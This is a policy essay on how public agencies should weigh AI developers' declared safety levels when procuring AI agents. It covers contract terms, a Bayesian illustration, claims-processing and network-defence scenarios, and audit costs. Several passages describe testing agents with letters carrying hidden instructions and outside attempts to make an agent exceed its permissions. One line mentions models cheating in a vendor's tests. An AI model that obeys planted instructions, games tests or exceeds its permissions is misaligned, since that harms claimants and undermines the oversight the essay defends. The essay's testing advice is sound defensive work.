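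Another part of the Act may give a European agency more practical help. It requires developers to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, so an integrator can't easily claim that it has no way to learn about the model its product uses. An American agency can't enforce this duty, but it can ask an integrator that also sells in Europe for the same documents.

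### A clause that would fill the gaps

An agency can usually add terms to its own order if they don't conflict with the main contract. For an AI agent that can change records, a supplementary clause could require the contractor to:

1. Name the exact model version, the safeguards that are on, and any public safeguards that are off.
2. Attach a dated copy of the system card, and state whether it covers this version.
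3. Report the developer's declared levels and the framework version behind them, without guaranteeing that the developer's judgment is right.
4. Warrant the results of a short list of named tests on the delivered product, including one with hidden instructions.
5. Report within two business days of learning that the developer has changed a level, reworded a threshold, loosened a safeguard, corrected the card or found a serious fault that could affect the product.
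6. Keep the old version running for 30 days after offering a new one, or make the agent read-only until the agency has tested the replacement.
7. Let the agency run private tests on the live system and share the results with other agencies.
8. Accept suspension without payment, and termination without a fee, if a warranty proves false or a required notice never comes.

The third and fourth terms deliberately treat judgments and measurements differently. If developers had to guarantee every statement in a system card, their lawyers would shorten the cards, and buyers would lose the admissions of faults that make the cards worth reading. A result on a named test of a named version is much safer to guarantee, because the contractor can run the test before signing.

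Developers might refuse even these notice terms. A county that spends $40,000 a year is unlikely to change a frontier company's terms. GSA has a much better chance because it negotiates for the whole federal government, and it could put the notice terms into its OneGov agreements without waiting for formal rulemaking. Complying would take the developer little extra work, since it already knows when it changes a level and usually publishes the news.

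Integrators need slightly different terms, because they may learn of a change only when the developer announces it. The two-day deadline should start when the developer announces the change or notifies the integrator, whichever comes first. If the developer won't promise to notify the integrator, the integrator should say so in its offer and commit to checking the developer's publications every week. It can also rerun the hidden-instruction test every month without the developer's cooperation.

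## How much weight a declared level deserves in a purchase

Contract terms give an agency rights if a safety claim proves wrong, but the agency has to decide how far to believe the claim before signing. Even a true declared level can have almost no bearing on the job the agency wants done.

### The argument for relying on the declaration

An official who treats a declared level as evidence that a purchase is safe is relying on four premises:

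1. The developer knows the model best.
2. A false statement would cost the developer.
3. The level concerns harms the agency cares about.
4. The model the developer tested is the system the agency will receive.

The official needs all four premises to hold. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes between evidence that independently supports a claim and premises that each cover only part of it. If two independent tests support a claim and one fails, the other still gives some confidence. But a declaration about the wrong model gives none, even if it is honest and expert.

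The developer nearly always knows the model best, because it trained the model and has usually studied versions without safeguards, which no customer sees. But its knowledge has limits. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. An experienced caseworker also knows far more than any developer about which mistakes in a disability file do the most damage.

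The threat of punishment is better at deterring developers from inventing test results than from making generous judgments, and it can't prevent honest mistakes. Developers also have a reason to understate their level, because a higher one can oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release.

For most civilian work, a declared level covers harms that aren't relevant to the purchase. It does cover relevant harms for a laboratory that handles pathogens, or for an agency that lets an AI agent run code on its servers.

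The premise about the delivered system holds best when an agency buys the exact version in the system card, with the same safeguards, directly from the developer, and even then only until the next update. It fails when the agency buys an agent from an integrator. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the safety of a model, as benchmarks measure it, from the safety of an agent doing regulated work. One of its example rules is that an agent must never approve a loan that exceeds the applicant's debt-to-income limit. A benefits agency might similarly require that its agent never change a recorded income without a caseworker's approval. The model's developer can't have tested the agent against that rule, because it doesn't know the rule exists.

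*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly recommends that outside evaluators' findings apply only to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer, a family of models or a brand.

### How far a self-report should change an official's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much weight a declared safety level deserves when the developer would probably have declared it even if it were false. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers.

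Suppose an official starts out 80% confident that a model's safeguards are adequate. A developer with adequate safeguards declares them adequate 98% of the time. A developer with inadequate safeguards may not know about the problem, or may judge its own work kindly, and makes the same declaration 70% of the time. If A means that the safeguards are adequate and D means that the developer declares them so, then:

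P(A | D) = P(D | A) × P(A) / [P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | not A) × P(not A)]

= (0.98 × 0.80) / (0.98 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.784 / 0.924 ≈ 0.85

The declaration raises the official's confidence by only five points.

Now suppose an independent assessor checks the safeguards. Adequate safeguards pass this check 90% of the time and inadequate ones 20% of the time. Starting from 0.85:

(0.90 × 0.85) / (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15) ≈ 0.96

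The same method gives the official's confidence after other results:

| What the official learns | Confidence that the safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 |
| The developer declares them adequate | 0.85 |
| The developer declares them adequate and they pass the independent check | 0.96 |
| The developer declares them adequate but they fail the independent check | 0.41 |
| The developer does not declare them adequate | 0.21 |

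A pass on the independent check would have raised confidence to about 0.95 even if the official had ignored the declaration. But the official learns a lot if the developer does not declare its safeguards adequate, because a developer with adequate safeguards would almost always declare them so.

The result depends heavily on the 70% figure. If only 20% of developers with inadequate safeguards declared them adequate, the declaration alone would raise confidence to 0.95. Experience in defence contracting suggests that a high figure is at least plausible. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers in which 70% claimed to comply with the security rules on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. Even if every compliant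 supplier claimed compliance, about two-thirds of the non-compliant ones did too. Frontier developers probably understand their models better than a small manufacturer understands its network, so the figure for them may well be lower.

### When a second check adds nothing

The rise in the official's confidence from 0.85 to 0.96 assumes that inadequate safeguards that passed the developer's tests have only a 20% chance of passing the assessor's. This is reasonable if the assessor designs new attacks. If the assessor reruns the developer's tests, safeguards that passed the first time will nearly always pass again, whether or not they are adequate. Suppose they pass 99% of the time if adequate and 95% if not. A second favourable report then leaves the official's confidence at about 0.85.

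An assessor might also write new tests but let the developer choose the scenarios. If inadequate safeguards then passed 60% of the time, and adequate ones still passed 90% of the time, confidence would rise to about 0.89.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software written by AI agents. It recommends that organizations treat the builder's tests as part of development, not as evidence that the software is ready for release. M-25-22 reduces the overlap by telling agencies to keep their test data from the vendor, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to make sure that vendors haven't trained their systems directly on the test data.

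Independent tests can also be wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* reports experiments in which such tests blocked some correct programs, almost always because the tests were invalid. So a vendor should be able to dispute a failed test, and the official should see the disputed test and the vendor's reasons as well as the final verdict.

Few contracting officers will want to calculate probabilities, and they don't need to. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on how to argue that a critical system is safe, mostly favours rating evidence as low, medium or high rather than assigning it numbers. Officers can get most of the benefit of Bayes' rule by asking whether they would probably have received the same document if the product were unsafe.

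The 0.96 is also a level of confidence that the developer's safeguards are adequate for the dangers the developer tracks. It does not mean that an agent will handle 96% of disability claims correctly.

### A purchase worked through

Suppose an integrator offers a federal agency an AI agent that processes disability claims. It reads medical letters, looks for missing evidence, updates case files and recommends decisions to caseworkers. The agent runs on a frontier model that its developer places below its own upper threshold for biological weapons.

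The Social Security Administration processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). If an AI agent handled a tenth of those claims and mishandled 1% of that share, it would affect 2,300 people. But 830,000 claims were still waiting, so refusing to buy the agent could also hurt claimants. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) describes a complex process with several steps before anyone receives a payment, so a letter that the agent misfiles at the start could affect every later step.

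By the time of the decision, the agency might have five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declared level | The developer's judgment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and which safeguards follow from it | Whether the agent handles claims properly |
| System card | How the model did in the developer's tests, including those with hidden instructions | The effect of the integrator's prompts, filters and tools |
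| FedRAMP authorization | Whether the cloud service controls access, keeps logs and protects data | The model's behaviour, and the agency's own settings |
| Outside assessment of the model | Whether someone else found similar capabilities or faults | The finished agent, unless the assessor tested it |
| Agency trial | How often this version of the agent fails on the agency's own kinds of case | Rare failures, new attacks and later versions |

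These cover different parts of the question, so strength in one, such as an excellent FedRAMP package, can't make up for a gap in another, such as a missing trial. The integrator's own paperwork may not fill the gaps either, since more than half the vendors' forms in the FactSheet study gave no performance results.

The trial deserves most of the agency's effort. Staff could start with closed cases whose final outcomes, including any appeals, they know. They could then add 300 varied letters with hidden instructions. An agent that obeyed such instructions 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure, so a clean result would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. It would be weaker evidence if the letters were all much alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem in safety-critical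 software, where an assessor who wrongly treats related tests as independent may overestimate the software's reliability.

The agency could also run the trial with more than one integrator. Officials on Maven, a military AI programme, told GAO that they gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases.

Even after a good trial, nobody will have checked:

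- whether an attacker who studies the agent for months can find a trick the testers missed
- whether caseworkers will still catch mistakes after a year of mostly correct suggestions
- whether the agent makes more errors with rare illnesses that hardly appeared in the trial
- how the next version of the model will behave

The official who accepts the risk should have this list in writing. M-25-21 already requires that official to sign an impact assessment, which would be a natural place for it. The integrator can help write the list but can't decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, because the agency would then be relying on self-certification again.

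If the trial goes well, the agency should buy the agent but withhold most of its write access at first. Reasonable conditions would be:

1. For the first 90 days, the agent proposes changes and caseworkers enter them.
2. The agent can then record simple facts by itself, such as which documents have arrived, provided an outside tester has first tried to mislead it with letters of the tester's own design.
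3. A caseworker continues to approve every change to income, medical findings, payment details or eligibility.
4. The contract names the model version and gives the agency notice of changes, the right to run private tests and the right to suspend the agent.
5. The agency decides before the trial which failure rates would make it reject or suspend the agent.
6. The official who accepted the risk reviews the list of unchecked items whenever the model changes.

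The third condition takes a lot of staff time. If caseworkers spent five minutes on each of 230,000 claims, the reviews would take about 19,000 hours a year, or the work of ten or eleven full-time employees. An agency without enough staff should give the agent fewer claims rather than drop the review.

The declared level hardly affects this decision, so it should be background information. A higher tier would be a reason to ask about filters that might block medical questions, but it wouldn't make the agent better or worse at reading a doctor's letter. The agency could still give points to each bidder that can name the exact model, its level and the safeguards that are on, whichever tier the model is in. An integrator that can't answer probably won't be able to pass on the developer's warnings later.

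If the integrator refuses to allow private tests, the agency should reject the offer regardless of the model's level.

### The same model as a drafting assistant

Now suppose the agency wants the same model to draft emails and public notices, without access to records or the ability to send anything. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* similarly notes that a model may need independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

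Here too the declared level should be background information. The agency needs an approved service, suitable terms on what the vendor does with the text, and perhaps an afternoon for employees to try the assistant on ordinary work. An outside assessment would cost more than it was worth, because an employee can discard a bad draft.

The agency has to watch what employees ask the assistant to draft. If caseworkers start pasting in medical evidence and asking for reasons to refuse a claim, the assistant is helping to decide claims, even though it has no access to the case files. The agency would then need to reassess it as a claims tool.

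### An agent that defends the network

In the third purchase, the agent looks for flaws in the agency's network, installs patches and disconnects computers that seem to be under attack. The developer's cybersecurity finding is now directly relevant, because an agent that can find flaws may also be able to exploit them.

Buyers should therefore require bidders to disclose the current cybersecurity finding as a condition of entry. Each bidder would have to state the finding for the exact version on offer, describe the tests behind it, and list the safeguards the developer has relaxed for defensive work. A bidder using an Anthropic model would supply the cyber test results, because Anthropic has no formal cyber tier.

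The agency should not set a maximum tier. A ban on models with a Critical finding would exclude GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. The agency should not award points for a high tier either, because that would give vendors a reason to advertise how dangerous their models are. It can measure useful skill better with a trial on a copy of its network, where it will also see which defensive tasks the commercial version refuses.

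The finding should help determine how strictly the agency isolates the agent. Will reports that Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called a human in the loop "untenable", would let agents run without a person only with a good risk management framework, an analysis of the networks, and a "demilitarized zone" (a buffer between an organization's internal systems and the internet).

Requiring a person to approve every step might defeat the purpose of a defensive agent, since an intruder could spread while the agent waited. OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms have to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency could let the agent disconnect an office laptop by itself but require a person's approval to shut down the payment server. A hospital would need tighter limits, because disconnecting the wrong machine could interrupt someone's treatment.

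This purchase justifies an outside assessment of the finished agent, including attempts to make it exceed its permissions. The agency will also need skilled staff after the award. Officials responsible for a network-alert system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told GAO that they depended on experts to oversee the vendor but had trouble accessing data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, which delayed their work.

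### Accept every declaration, or ignore them all

For an agency that wants one rule for every purchase, the simplest would be to accept the level each developer declares, which would save time and expert labour. Governments rely widely on self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found it in 90 of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions allowed either and are in both counts. Independent checks were concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, and were less common in rules written for AI.

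The fact that a rule is common doesn't show that it works well, and accepting declarations would save less time than it seems. VA leaders who told GAO that awards can take two years blamed market research requirements and a contract approval process that can last a year. Skipping a trial of the product would shorten neither. For the drafting assistant, accepting the developer's statements does little harm because little depends on them. For the claims agent, the agency would be relying on a declaration that doesn't cover what it needs to know.

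The opposite policy is to ignore declarations because developers write their own thresholds and judge their own results. This would keep an official from giving a tier too much weight, but it would also discard the developer's admissions, which in the Bayesian example cut confidence from 0.80 to 0.21. An agency that ignored a new Critical finding might leave a cyber agent on a network that was no longer isolated well enough, and it would save only the minutes it takes to read the finding.

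### Demand an outside audit every time

Universal audits would give agencies better evidence if there were enough good auditors. The Pentagon suspended outside assessments under CMMC, which shows how quickly cost and capacity can become problems. Schoemaker reports an official estimate of about $14,300 a year for self-assessment under that programme and $37,000 for outside assessment and certification.

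Auditing all 3,611 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025 would cost about $134 million a year at $37,000 each. Auditing only the 12% that agencies classed as high-impact would cost about $16 million. These figures are rough because $37,000 is the cost of a cybersecurity assessment, and a serious test of an AI agent could cost far more. Agencies may also find it harder to find qualified people than to fund the audits.

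Universal audits would also spread the conflict of interest that *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) criticizes among cloud assessors, who are paid by the companies they evaluate. Most of the audits would still reach AI Assurance Level 1 at best.

### Match the checking to the risk

Schoemaker proposed a middle course in May 2024, drawing on two decades of federal cybersecurity rules. The government would sort AI systems by risk, set requirements for each category, and use the categories to decide which suppliers need an audit. Outside auditors would supply expertise that agencies lack, but an official would always make the final decision.

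In the dispute over CMMC, Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private assessors would in effect decide which companies could bid for defence work, a decision that belongs to the government. FedRAMP avoided this problem because its assessors report to officials who make the decision. Schoemaker thought outside audits would be easier for AI than under CMMC, because an auditor could examine one product instead of a company's entire practice.

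The proposal is sound but leaves agencies with two difficulties. Its audits check whether suppliers follow risk management standards, but a supplier could follow good procedures and still sell an agent that misreads letters. An audit of a single product also goes out of date when the product's model changes.

The risk categories are another weak point. Under the OMB rules of the time, Schoemaker complained, an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line had the same minimum requirements as the guidance system of a missile. M-25-21 replaced those rules with a single high-impact category, which makes even fewer distinctions. An agency therefore has to make its own, and what the system can change is a good place to start:

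| What the system can do | Suitable checks before use |
|---|---|
| Draft text that an employee edits | Vendor documents and a short staff trial |
| Read records and influence decisions | A full agency trial with private test cases |
| Change records or send payments | The same trial, limited permissions, and outside attempts to mislead the agent |
| Run code or control a network | A trial on an isolated copy of the network, and an outside assessment of whether the agent can exceed its permissions |

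An agency should move a system up this scale if its mistakes would be hard to reverse or affect very many people. A low tier declared by the developer never justifies skipping the agency's own trial.

### Agencies that cannot run a trial

A small agency may have no data scientist and only a few people who understand its case files, but those people can still run a useful test. If they give the agent 50 letters containing hidden instructions and it ignores the instructions in all 50, they can be fairly confident that it would obey them in fewer than about 6% of similar letters. That result is too weak to justify unsupervised write access, but the test could expose a bad product in a day.

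The agency can also use a larger agency's results. Vought directed GSA to build an online repository where federal agencies share tools and knowledge about buying AI. M-25-22 prohibits contract terms that stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's test methods and results internally. To share them with another agency, the larger agency may need an explicit contract term, which it has to request before award. For example, FEMA could not share a damage-assessment tool's output with federal and state partners because it hadn't obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract.

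Another agency's trial is useful only if the buyer gets the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions, and handles similar documents. A result from disability claims might apply reasonably well to another disability programme but poorly to farm loans. OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so a small agency that finds a good match can avoid much of the paperwork.

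Schoemaker recommended a central government office, a "centre of excellence", to oversee and support assessments. GSA could do part of this by extending the tests it already runs on USAi from models to complete agents. It would need to keep some test cases secret, replace them regularly, and test the products small agencies buy, which may come from integrators the big departments have never heard of.

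Until such help exists, an agency that can neither test an agent nor use a relevant test result from elsewhere should not give the agent write access, whatever level the developer has declared. The agency can still use the model for drafting, or let an agent find documents that a caseworker then reads in full.
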